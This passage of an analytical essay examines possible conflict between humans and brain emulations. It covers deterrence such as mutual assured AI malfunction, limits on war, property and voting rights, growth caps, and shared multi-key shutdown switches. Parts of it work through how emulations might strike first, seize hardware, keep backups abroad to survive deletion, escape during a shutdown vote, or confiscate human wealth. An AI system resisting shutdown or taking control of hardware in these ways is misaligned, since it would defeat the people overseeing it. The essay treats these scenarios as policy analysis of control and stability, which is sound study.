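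A government's threat to delete nine in ten copies of an emulation would mean little to the copies as a group, because the group would almost certainly survive. If each of a hundred copies had an independent 90% chance of deletion, the chance that none would survive would be about one in 38,000.

Shulman's example depends on how quickly the survivors could rebuild. A group reduced to a tenth of its size has to double a little more than three times to recover. If its hardware doubled every month, as in a very fast-growing economy of emulations, recovery would take just over three months. If its hardware doubled every three years, recovery would take about ten years, during which humans or rival groups could overtake it. Even members that didn't fear deletion would have reason to avoid that. If chips were scarce, humans could therefore still deter a superorganism by threatening its hardware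 and its ability to replace that hardware, which it would need whatever its goals were.

Copies that care little about being deleted would be harder to deter but also easier to reassure. An emulation that regards a copy in another building as a continuation of itself loses little if humans switch off its own building, so it has less reason to strike first. The dangerous case would be a superorganism whose aims required controlling the hardware. Its motive for attacking would not be fear, so reassurance would not help, and threats against its members would not stop it.

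It is uncertain how many emulations would think this way. Shulman relies partly on the 2009 survey of philosophers mentioned earlier, but he concedes that it asked only about a person's future successor, not about a copy living at the same time, which is the case that matters for self-sacrifice. Competition would also need time and a large market to favour superorganisms. A dozen emulations that each cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour would be supported by sponsors rather than compete in a market, and they would probably feel the same way about death as the people they were copied from.

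### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage rather than retaliation. They argued that no great power would let a rival be the only one with superintelligent AI, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if necessary, going on to bomb data centres and power supplies. If every government expected this, none would attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

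Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to act first. It therefore needs no forces able to survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They think states could carry out such sabotage because the data centres that train leading AI systems cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. To make the arrangement calmer, they recommend inspections, talks about which projects are unacceptable, and a ladder of responses that starts with mild sabotage. They also advise states not to protect their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

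Some critics doubt that the threat is severe enough. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotage is meant to work by denial, but developers who lose a training run can usually return to an earlier saved version. In a limited sample of AI war games reported in the essay, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Wildeford also doubts the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

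Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point to a different weakness. A state that gives up its project for fear of sabotage loses the project, just as it would if it went ahead and was sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating threats would still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to talk.

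*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticizes MAIM on the grounds that governments could misjudge how close their rivals are to superintelligence. American spies might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service, which could lead to an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new training method that needed few chips, and the United States would not act at all. If each government knew that the other might misjudge it, each would have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers, with or without MAIM.

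Delaney divides the proposal into three predictions and estimates how likely each is. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (about 70%), the second is that China would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay the project by six months (60%), and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three are right. The figures are personal judgements, and multiplying them treats the predictions as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

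All of these writers discuss rival states building AI. In a version of MAIM for emulations, humans might threaten to shut down any group that ran more than an agreed number of copies, and emulations might threaten to sabotage any system that could delete all their backups at once. Each threat would target an attempt to gain complete control, and neither side would threaten the other's existence as long as the other kept within its limits.

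Rehman's objection would be much weaker here. A state that obeys a ban on superintelligence loses its project, but emulations would keep their lives by obeying the limit on copies and could lose them by breaking it. The observation problem would be worse, because a wrongly suspected state would lose some months of work, whereas a wrongly suspected emulation with no backup might die. Even if humans made such a mistake against a given group of emulations only once in fifty years on average, the group would have about a one-in-three chance of suffering one within twenty years. The emulations would want protection against mistakes, such as spare power or a copy abroad, but these would also make the human threat less effective.

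The arrangement would also not really be mutual at first, because humans could carry out their threat by opening a few circuit breakers, while emulations would have to break into a system that human security staff, probably with AI help, were guarding.

Other writers at RAND seek stability through the ability to withstand an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on Cold War measures. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

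Humans could adopt part of this approach without alarming emulations much. Hospitals that could run for a week without the internet, and waterworks with valves that staff could turn by hand, would make hostile hackers less dangerous and threaten nobody. They would also reduce whatever power emulations had to retaliate, much as a missile shield would, but early emulations would have little of that power to lose, and humans who felt safer would have less reason to cut the electricity at the first sign of trouble. Emulations would find it harder to become more resilient without causing alarm, because most of what would help them survive an attack would also prevent humans from shutting them down.

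### Limits on fighting

Even if deterrence failed, the two sides might be able to keep the war limited. Goldstein treats this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Both prefer a limited war, but a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

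Schelling argued that opponents reach that confidence without negotiating by looking for focal points, meaning solutions that stand out to everyone. In Goldstein's example, several people each win a prize if they silently choose the same number, and most choose 1. In war, focal points include rivers, coastlines and the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. Schelling thought an island made a good stopping place because any line drawn across it would be arbitrary, while everyone can see when an army has crossed the water. Armies can respect such limits even when they have good military reasons to ignore them. In the Korean War, for instance, the United States and China kept their fight to the Korean peninsula.

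Schelling also thought it important that a limit apply to both sides, so that each could answer a violation in kind. In 1962, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara proposed aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces and sparing its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities.

Goldstein fears that wars between humans and AI systems would lack such limits. Any general-purpose AI could fight, so there might be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of their own. AI systems might also have no cities or territory. Their data centres could stand inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing their own people. If there is no AI equivalent of a bombed city, even a simple policy of retaliating in kind becomes hard to apply.

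Emulations would fit this description less well because they would remember learning the conventions of human warfare. An emulated schoolteacher would know what a civilian is and what people think of those who attack hospitals. Goldstein's illustration with numbers depends on shared cultural knowledge of this kind, and emulations would start with all of it.

Early emulations would also have something like cities. They would live in a few large buildings with fences and addresses, and Hanson forecasts that they would still be concentrated in a handful of dense centres later on. The fences would mark clear boundaries, so humans could agree to leave the buildings alone as long as emulations left human hospitals and waterworks alone, and either side would quickly notice a violation.

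Civilians and soldiers would be much harder to tell apart. An emulated schoolteacher would be as much a civilian as the person she was copied from, but an operator could pause her and run an emulated hacker on the same chips as soon as his file loaded. Humans outside the building would not know whether it housed civilians or soldiers. Running at several times human speed, the schoolteacher could also train as a hacker in much less time than a human recruit would need.

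The location of the data centres would also matter. AI Frontiers lists remote siting among the measures in the MAIM proposal, so that states can sabotage data centres without killing civilians nearby. Housing emulations at a remote site would make a human attack less likely to grow into a general war, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for humans not to attack. Emulations might therefore prefer to live next to a hospital on the same power line, and humans would have reason to object that they were hiding behind patients.

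The most natural limit on conflict might be to pause emulations instead of deleting them. A paused emulation would be much like a prisoner of war, unable to fight and safe from further harm as long as its captors preserved the file. Humans could promise not to delete emulations, and emulations could promise not to kill humans in return. Both sides would understand the difference between reversible and irreversible harm, and each could retaliate in kind if the other broke its promise.

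Either side could kill by accident. If a raid cut a building's electricity and the batteries ran out before every emulation could save its state, the raid would destroy any mind that had no recent backup. If emulations shut down part of the power grid to stop the raid, somebody on a ventilator at home might die. Deletion would also be easy to conceal. A government could wipe a captured emulation's file and claim that it was still in storage, and the other emulations would find out only when they asked for the prisoner back.

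Goldstein suggests creating focal points where none exist. Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that any war would be over its borders. They could build separate civilian and military systems. Or they could adapt an idea the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955 and announce in advance which computing cluster the AI side would lose for each human city it destroyed.

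Szilard's idea would need a rate of exchange between emulation and human lives, and the two sides would disagree about it. If the world's chips could run only about 2,000 emulations, losing one would be the same share of their population as losing four million humans. Emulations might think that a fair rate. Humans would count an emulation as one human life at most, and those who thought of emulations as software would not count them at all.

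## Shared law and shared control of hardware

A rate of exchange between human and emulated lives assumes two sides trading losses. Models of war also assume two sides, with no authority above them that could protect one from the other. These assumptions may not hold for humans and emulations, who might live under one government and quarrel mostly with their own kind.

### Whether there would be two camps

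Emulations would at first work for companies or governments in particular countries. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories each ran ten emulations of their own engineers. The American emulations would remember American schools and have American parents, and in a war between the two countries most would presumably want their own country to win. In a crisis, they might guard American data centres against Chinese emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg see a danger of this kind in easily stolen computing time, which they expect to destabilise human geopolitics.

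The law could also divide emulations by giving them different protections. A citizen could sue an operator that cut her power. An employee without citizenship could hold the company to her contract but would lose the chips she ran on when it ended. An emulation that the company owned would have no legal recourse and might be transferred to a new owner in a merger. In a Gizmodo article, Sandberg mentions illegal copying as a risk, and the article adds that people may dispute who owns a brain scan. One copy of a woman might therefore be a citizen in one country while another copy of her is treated as stolen property elsewhere.

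Emulations' interests would differ too. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, says that an emulation that had become too inflexible to support itself would face erasure, whereas a faster one might earn enough to retire. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on the same book, describes emulations who retire on their savings and run at a thousandth of human speed to make the money last, experiencing about a week every twenty years. Such an emulation would have more in common with a rich human than with a working emulation, since both would live on investments, react slowly and lose heavily if anyone confiscated property.

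Emulations are most likely to unite over the threat of being switched off. If one government deleted its emulations after an accident, emulations everywhere would learn that they shared a danger their human relatives did not. Goldstein, writing about AI, describes how politicians might create such a division deliberately. As AI systems displace workers, leaders could blame the systems for the damage and start a war as a distraction. Some scholars think Argentina started the 1982 Falklands war to distract from trouble at home.

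To act as a camp, emulations would also have to organise. Goldstein imagines AI systems starting with strikes, then pooling money for research, adopting voting rules, paying for a police force and finally collecting taxes. Emulations might do this faster, because some would remember running unions and town councils. Goldstein also repeats Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. Ten copies of one army sergeant would not have this problem, though ten emulations from ten countries might.

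Goldstein proposes giving AI systems citizenship or other rights in existing states, so that they identify with those states instead of with one another. For most emulations, this would mean keeping a national identity they already had, but a generic emulation pooled from many brains would have none.

### How neighbours come to face each other like states

Even people who have shared a government for decades can split into two camps. Barry Posen's *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993) applied Jervis's ideas to Yugoslavia as it broke apart. When the central government fails, each ethnic group has to protect itself and judge whether its neighbours are a threat, whether the threat will grow, and whether it must act at once.

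New groups usually have little more than rifles and volunteers, so how dangerous they look depends on how firmly their members stick together. When a group builds solidarity to defend itself, its neighbours see people who would be willing to attack. A large clan of copies of one person could alarm humans in the same way, because its members would start with identical loyalties.

Groups also judge one another by what each did the last time nobody restrained it. Croats and Serbs remembered the Second World War, which killed about 487,000 Serbs and 207,000 Croats by an estimate that Posen cites. Families passed down stories of the war, and politicians then used them in speeches. Humans and emulations would have no past war to remember, which should help. But emulations would know how many test copies researchers had run and deleted before getting one right, and that number might shape their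 initial view of humans.

Geography made matters worse in Yugoslavia. Many Serbs lived in scattered settlements inside Croatia, and Serbia could rescue them only by attacking quickly. Emulations in a data centre would be in a more extreme version of this position. Emulations elsewhere could save them only by copying them out before the power went off. Copying an early emulation over a fast connection would take three to five days, so the rescuers would have to start before anyone had made a threat.

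Uneven access to weapons gave the stronger side a reason to act quickly. In October 1990 the Yugoslav army began impounding the heavy weapons stored for Croatia's territorial defence, which widened a Serbian advantage that was likely to shrink later. Posen adds that when arms are scarce, even a small depot is worth raiding. Conscription had taught most Yugoslav men which weapons to steal and how to use them, so stolen weapons strengthened whoever took them. Captured chips would strengthen a group of emulations even faster, because they could run more of its members as soon as the files had loaded.

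Posen also blames small bands of fanatics, whose attacks on civilians confirm the other group's fears while their leaders deny responsibility. He thinks the United Nations unintentionally rewards early attacks, because it tends to arrange ceasefires once one side has won what it wanted and then protects those gains. A mediator who froze a dispute over hardware would likewise favour whichever side held the machines at the time.

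Posen thought Russia and Ukraine were much less likely to fight than Serbs and Croats, because the two countries both had nuclear weapons on their soil and their shared history was less bloody. Ukraine's 12 million Russians mostly did not live in isolated pockets, and many served in its armed forces. But he warned that Russian nationalists might become much more assertive once the last nuclear weapon had left Ukraine. That happened in 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. These events fit his warning, though much else changed in those years and fear may not have been Russia's main motive.

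Data centres could take a cheap precaution modelled on the mixed army. If emulations worked on the operator's security staff and humans worked in emulation-run companies, neither group could easily prepare an attack without members of the other noticing.

Posen starts from the collapse of a state, which early emulations are unlikely to face because they would need a large cluster and a reliable supply of at least seven megawatts, and few collapsing countries can offer these. But a healthy state can also leave some residents unprotected. In the spring of 1990, Croatia redefined its Serbs as a minority instead of one of its constituent nations, asked them for a loyalty oath and planned to replace Serbian police with Croats. If a parliament reclassified emulations from citizens to licensed software, they would have more to fear than Croatia's Serbs did, even if the courts worked perfectly for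 everyone else.

Somalia is a harder case for Posen's account. Siad Barre's government had attacked some of the country's clans for years before it fell in 1991, so many Somalis had reason to fear the state before they had reason to fear their neighbours. Emulations would probably also have reason to fear the state first, because a strong government able to switch them off could harm them more than a weak one.

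Posen thinks outsiders can sometimes help by threatening not to act. They can warn a state that it will get little sympathy if it abuses a minority and then begins to lose a war with it. Foreign governments could similarly tell data-centre owners that anyone who mistreated emulations would get no help in recovering a hacked building. The threat would work only if those governments could detect the mistreatment.

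### Hanson on law, property and war

Hanson has argued since the 1990s that humans should live with emulations under shared law. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicts that wages will fall as emulations multiply but total wealth will rise. He concludes that everyone could do better by accepting emulations, "or at worse taxing them", than by trying to delay or segregate them.

Physical separation might come about anyway. Hanson's chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) forecasts that emulations will live in cities that are probably toxic to ordinary humans, who will control most of the rest of the Earth and live comfortably on investments in the emulations' economy. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), he calls these humans "marginalized", as foragers are today. The reviewer finds this use of the word bizarre. Replying to a critic on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts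 that the central moral question in his book is how the two kinds can live together peacefully and equitably. He also expects capital owners to keep receiving a large share of all income, and ownership to be very unequal.

Humans would then be rich, slow and unable to defend their property. Scientific American doubts that emulations would keep paying them. Slate Star Codex reports two of Hanson's reasons for hope. Rich emulations would hesitate to support confiscation for fear of being next, and slow emulated retirees would share humans' interests and might have as much political influence as older Americans have now. Hanson also expects little slavery among emulations, partly because employers would pay free workers only subsistence wages.

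Emulations could confiscate all human wealth and share it in proportion to what each already owned, but every emulation's property might be less safe afterwards. Whether rich emulations would hesitate to do this depends on how much there was to take. Suppose an emulation's investments pay it 1 a year and it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so they are worth 10 to it in total. It would weigh the risk to those investments against its share of the human wealth.

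| Human wealth compared with emulations' wealth | Yearly risk of losing its own property that would cancel an emulation's gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 11% |
| 200% | 22% |

If humans had become a tiny rich minority, a very small risk of chaos would be enough to deter emulations from confiscating their property. If humans still owned most of the world, emulations would hold back only if they expected chaos. At first, there would be too few emulations to confiscate anything, so the most dangerous period would come when they were strong enough to take human property and humans still had a great deal of it.

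Law would also have to keep up with emulations that think much faster than humans. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson thinks the era of emulations might last only a year or two in human time, though emulations would experience it as thousands of years. A lawsuit that took a human court two years could outlast the era. Emulated judges could work fast enough, but humans would then depend on courts whose proceedings they could not follow.

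Criminal law would need new rules too. Hanson asked in 1994 which copies the law should punish when one of them commits a crime. Punishing only the offender would hardly deter a clan that cares little about losing a copy, and punishing every copy would give the innocent ones a reason to resist arrest. Making the clan pay might work better. Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's view that clans are natural units for finance and legal liability. A clan that had deposited a large bond would have a reason to watch its own members, and it could not disown its fanatics as easily as the leaders Posen describes can disown theirs.

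There is less evidence about what Hanson expects of war itself. Slate Star Codex's review jokes that someone would probably bomb the building where a slow retiree lives, killing her a few minutes into her retirement by her own clock. The reviewer added this scenario, but slow emulations, like humans, would have to rely on others to keep the peace.

### Ownership of computing time

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if ownership of computing time were secure. Striking first would then gain an attacker less, because stolen chips would be unusable, and shifts in power would be slower and easier for rivals to see.

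Courts, police and the engineers who secure the machines would enforce this kind of ownership. But it would protect emulations only if they could be owners. If a company owns the chips, strict property law gives it a clear right to evict any emulation running on them. An emulation would need a lease that the owner could not cancel, which at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million a year. Few early emulations could pay that without a sponsor.

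A cheaper right might be a guaranteed day of running time each month, which would cost about a million dollars. It would prevent the indefinite storage that worries Sandberg, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks emulations have a right to live at the same pace as the rest of society. Gizmodo also raises the open question of whether they have that right.

Hanson's 1994 essay describes a more complete form of ownership, in which emulations afraid of piracy might choose to live in physical bodies whose skulls would destroy the brain inside if anyone broke in. An early emulation whose chips filled a hall could not do this, though a later one on much cheaper hardware might. The skull would protect the emulation from mind theft, but humans could still stop it from buying electricity.

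Some methods of enforcing ownership would also create new ways to switch emulations off. Suppose manufacturers built every chip to stop working unless its registered owner renewed a code. Stolen chips would soon be useless, so stealing them would be pointless. But owners could also stop any emulation on their chips by letting the code expire. A hacker or government that obtained the manufacturers' codes could stop every emulation in the world.

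### Contracts and property

Whether Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems make contracts and own property would work depends on how much trade would add to the value of peace. In their game, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and an unopposed attack 5,000, so trade would have to add more than 2,000 to the value of peace to give either side a reason to hold back. If trade doubled the value of peace to 6,000, a side would do better by holding back if it thought the other's chance of attacking was below 50%. If trade tripled it to 9,000, that threshold would rise to 80%.

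Both sides would have to share in the gains. If a company kept all the profit from an emulation's work, peace would still be worth only 3,000 to the emulation. It would still gain by attacking, and the company could foresee that. Competition could lead to this outcome. In Hanson's 1994 account, a few contract lawyers willing to copy themselves would be enough to drive wages in their trade down to the lowest any of them would accept. Even an emulation with full contract rights could therefore end up with almost nothing to lose. Owning shares or chips would give it a much larger stake in peace than a job would.

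A contract also binds only the people who sign it, but an operator, a landlord, a power company, a police force and a defence ministry might each be able to stop the same emulation. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the emulation would face a yearly risk of nearly 10%. Humans would face the same problem with a group of twenty emulations. If each had an independent 1% chance of locking the operators out, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%. Trade would lower only the risk from parties that profited from it, so a defence ministry that gained nothing from an emulation's work would be as likely to stop it as before.

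Trade could also end. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, contrasts two versions of the case for AI property rights. In Salib and Goldstein's version, AI systems keep hiring humans for work such as maintaining data centres, so the bargain would weaken once robots could do that work. Guive Assadi's version assumes that humans might have no useful work and live entirely off their investments. He thinks AI systems would still respect human property, because confiscating it might disrupt the capital markets that they also use.

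Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that every working complex economy has depended on secure property. He points out that even the Soviet Union accepted limited property rights after its first years, and that the most sustained attempt to abolish property took place in Cambodia in the 1970s, "with well-known results". AI systems that held property under the same law as humans would see an attack on human property as a threat to their own.

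But governments have often taken property from one group while protecting everyone else's. In the nineteenth century, the United States took most of the land of Native American nations, while settlers' titles remained safe enough to borrow against. Investors stayed calm because they could see where the confiscation would stop, and the line between emulations and biological humans would be just as easy to see.

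Some people, however, would be on both sides. A human who planned to become an emulation would have a strong interest in emulations' property rights, and an emulation whose children were biological humans would want them to inherit. The more such people there were, the harder it would be for either side to confiscate from the other without harming itself. Their numbers would depend on the price of a scan and the hardware, which only a handful of people could afford in the early years.

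Property rights would do little to stop power from shifting to emulations and might speed up the shift, because emulations could spend their profits on more chips. Human courts would enforce these rights at first, but emulations could later outvote humans or become too powerful for the courts to control.

### Votes and territory

Goldstein suggests bringing AI systems into democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another, which some scholars extend to civil wars. Debates and elections would also reduce uncertainty by showing each side what the other wanted and how much support it had.

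Giving each person one vote works badly when people can copy themselves, and Hanson warned in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes. In a country with 200 million voters, 2,000 emulations would have one vote in 100,000 and could not stop a law against them. If their number doubled every three years, they would equal the human voters in number in about fifty years, and if it doubled every month, in about seventeen months. Emulations would get almost no protection from voting while they were few, but could control the government once they outnumbered human voters.

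A constitution could instead give emulations a fixed share of seats, but Lebanon's experience suggests that such shares work less well as populations change. From 1943 its parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims, based on a census from 1932. The Muslim population grew faster, but the ratio stayed the same, and resentment over it was one of several causes of the civil war that began in 1975. Emulations could outgrow a fixed share much sooner than Lebanon's Muslims did.

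Giving each clan of copies one vote, whatever its size, would remove the political motive for copying. Hanson thinks large clans would have obvious candidates to represent them. But a clan of a million would then have the same voting power as a single emulation with no copies, and it would probably not accept that for long.

A territory would put distance between the two sides. Goldstein notes that armies usually get weaker the further they travel, which helps to keep distant states at peace, but that AI systems spread across the world's data centres would not have this protection. A territory in Antarctica, which he suggests, would give them borders. It would also end the problem of islands for emulations, because there would no longer be small groups that others might feel they had to rescue.

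But a state in Antarctica would be a single large island that needed imported chips and fuel, so humans could blockade it, and they could bomb it without killing their own people. Existing governments would also have to rewrite the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases and freezes territorial claims. The distance would also make it hard for emulations to serve customers. A signal would take at least 0.15 seconds to travel through 15,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, which an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as two and a half minutes.

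Handing over a territory to emulations would be one large concession instead of many small ones. Once emulations controlled their own power stations, humans could not easily take the land back, so a government unsure of their intentions would be most tempted to attack just before the handover. No court could enforce the agreement afterwards, so it would depend on deterrence between states. It would also create the two separate camps that shared citizenship was meant to prevent.

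Emulations might also gain control of a state without anyone's permission. Goldstein warns that AI systems could win a civil war in a country with weak political institutions, and suggests that other states commit in advance to intervening. Emulations might win such a war in a poor country with cheap hydroelectric power and a small army, or gain control by paying its government more than anyone else did.

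### Caps and taxes on growth

Goldstein proposes to deal with shifting power by limiting how fast AI systems improve and stopping them from improving one another. For emulations, the limit would apply mainly to their number and speed. In the earlier bargaining example, emulations that needed a fifth of the hardware's benefits to live on could keep the peace only if humans' chance of winning fell by no more than about two percentage points a year. If that chance started at 80%, the emulations' strength could grow by about 13% a year relative to humans', doubling in a little under six years.

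A cap on chips would not be enough to hold growth to that level. A program that halved the number of chips each emulation needed would double the population on the same hardware. Inspectors would have to examine the software to count running emulations and multiply by their speeds. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar problem. It limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the leading naval powers, but the signatories put more effort into cruisers, which it did not limit in number, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

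Governments would also have to enforce the cap on each other. Each would be safer if all kept to it, but each could gain an advantage by secretly running more emulations than its rivals. Loyal emulations might help their governments cheat. The cap might therefore fail because of a quarrel between two human states, with humans and emulations on both sides.

Even a cap that worked would not change the gain from striking first. Emulations would still run on hardware that humans could switch off. They might also expect the cap to keep them weak forever, which would give them less reason to wait for better terms.

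Hanson's second choice, a tax, would be easier to adjust. If every running copy had to pay a tax equal to the rent of its hardware, owners would stop making copies when wages fell to twice that rent, so the population would grow more slowly. The revenue could go to humans as a regular payment for not using their present strength. The tax would be hard to evade while early emulations filled large data centres, but much easier to evade once an emulation could run on a few servers. Emulations could also repeal the tax once they were stronger than humans, so humans who accepted it instead of seizing the hardware would be relying on an unenforceable promise.

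### Off-switches with more than one key

Humans and emulations could also share control of the off-switch. Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor nuclear missiles based in England from 1959 to 1963. A launch required two keys, and each country's officers held one. But the two countries were allies with the same enemy. A hostile group of emulations that held one of two keys to its own off-switch would refuse to turn its key.

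Adding a third key-holder changes this. Suppose each key-holder independently has a 5% chance of supporting an unjustified shutdown and a 5% chance of opposing a justified one.

| Who has to agree to a shutdown | Chance that an unjustified shutdown goes ahead | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
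| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring both of two keys for a shutdown protects emulations from a mistaken operator but makes a dangerous emulation harder to stop. Requiring two keys out of three makes both kinds of mistake rarer than a single key does. This assumes that key-holders err independently, and in a real crisis they wouldn't. Two human officials who had read the same alarming report would probably both vote to cut the power. The useful arrangement would give one key to humans, one to emulations and one to somebody both sides had chosen, so that neither side could win the vote alone.

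A shared switch would lower the gain from striking first, because a side that stole one key would still need another. It would reduce uncertainty if the third key-holder could inspect both sides and report its findings. It would do little to stop the emulations from growing in number, although the three key-holders could agree to change the rules gradually as the balance of power changed.

A hostile emulation running much faster than humans could escape during a vote. The rules could therefore let humans pause any emulation at once with their own key, but the site would restart it after three days unless a second key-holder agreed to keep it paused. Deleting an emulation's file would require all three keys. Emulations that trusted that they would be restarted would have much less to lose from a human mistake, and so less reason to strike first.

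The rules would also have to cover the physical equipment. A government with only one key could still cut the power line outside the fence or send soldiers to the circuit breakers. The third party would need its own guards and generators, and preferably an archive of saved emulations in another country, along with enough chips to restart them. The archive would be expensive, and humans might see it as a place from which emulations could rebuild after losing a war.

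It is hard to say who could be the third party. A foreign government might have emulations of its own and want to weaken a rival. An international agency would be more neutral but might have little power. Posen doubts that vague humanitarian promises make vulnerable groups feel safe. He thinks the American promise to defend West Germany was credible mainly because of elaborate preparations, including more than 300,000 American troops and thousands of nuclear warheads there. A third party could put something of its own at risk more cheaply by running its computers in the same building as the emulations, so that cutting the emulations' power would also cut off the third party's banks and ministries.

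A third key-holder would need the kind of access that nuclear inspectors have had, and a government can end that access. In December 2002, North Korea removed the seals and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had installed at its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. Other governments learned of this quickly and had years to decide how to respond, whereas emulations in a seized data centre might have only a few minutes of battery power.
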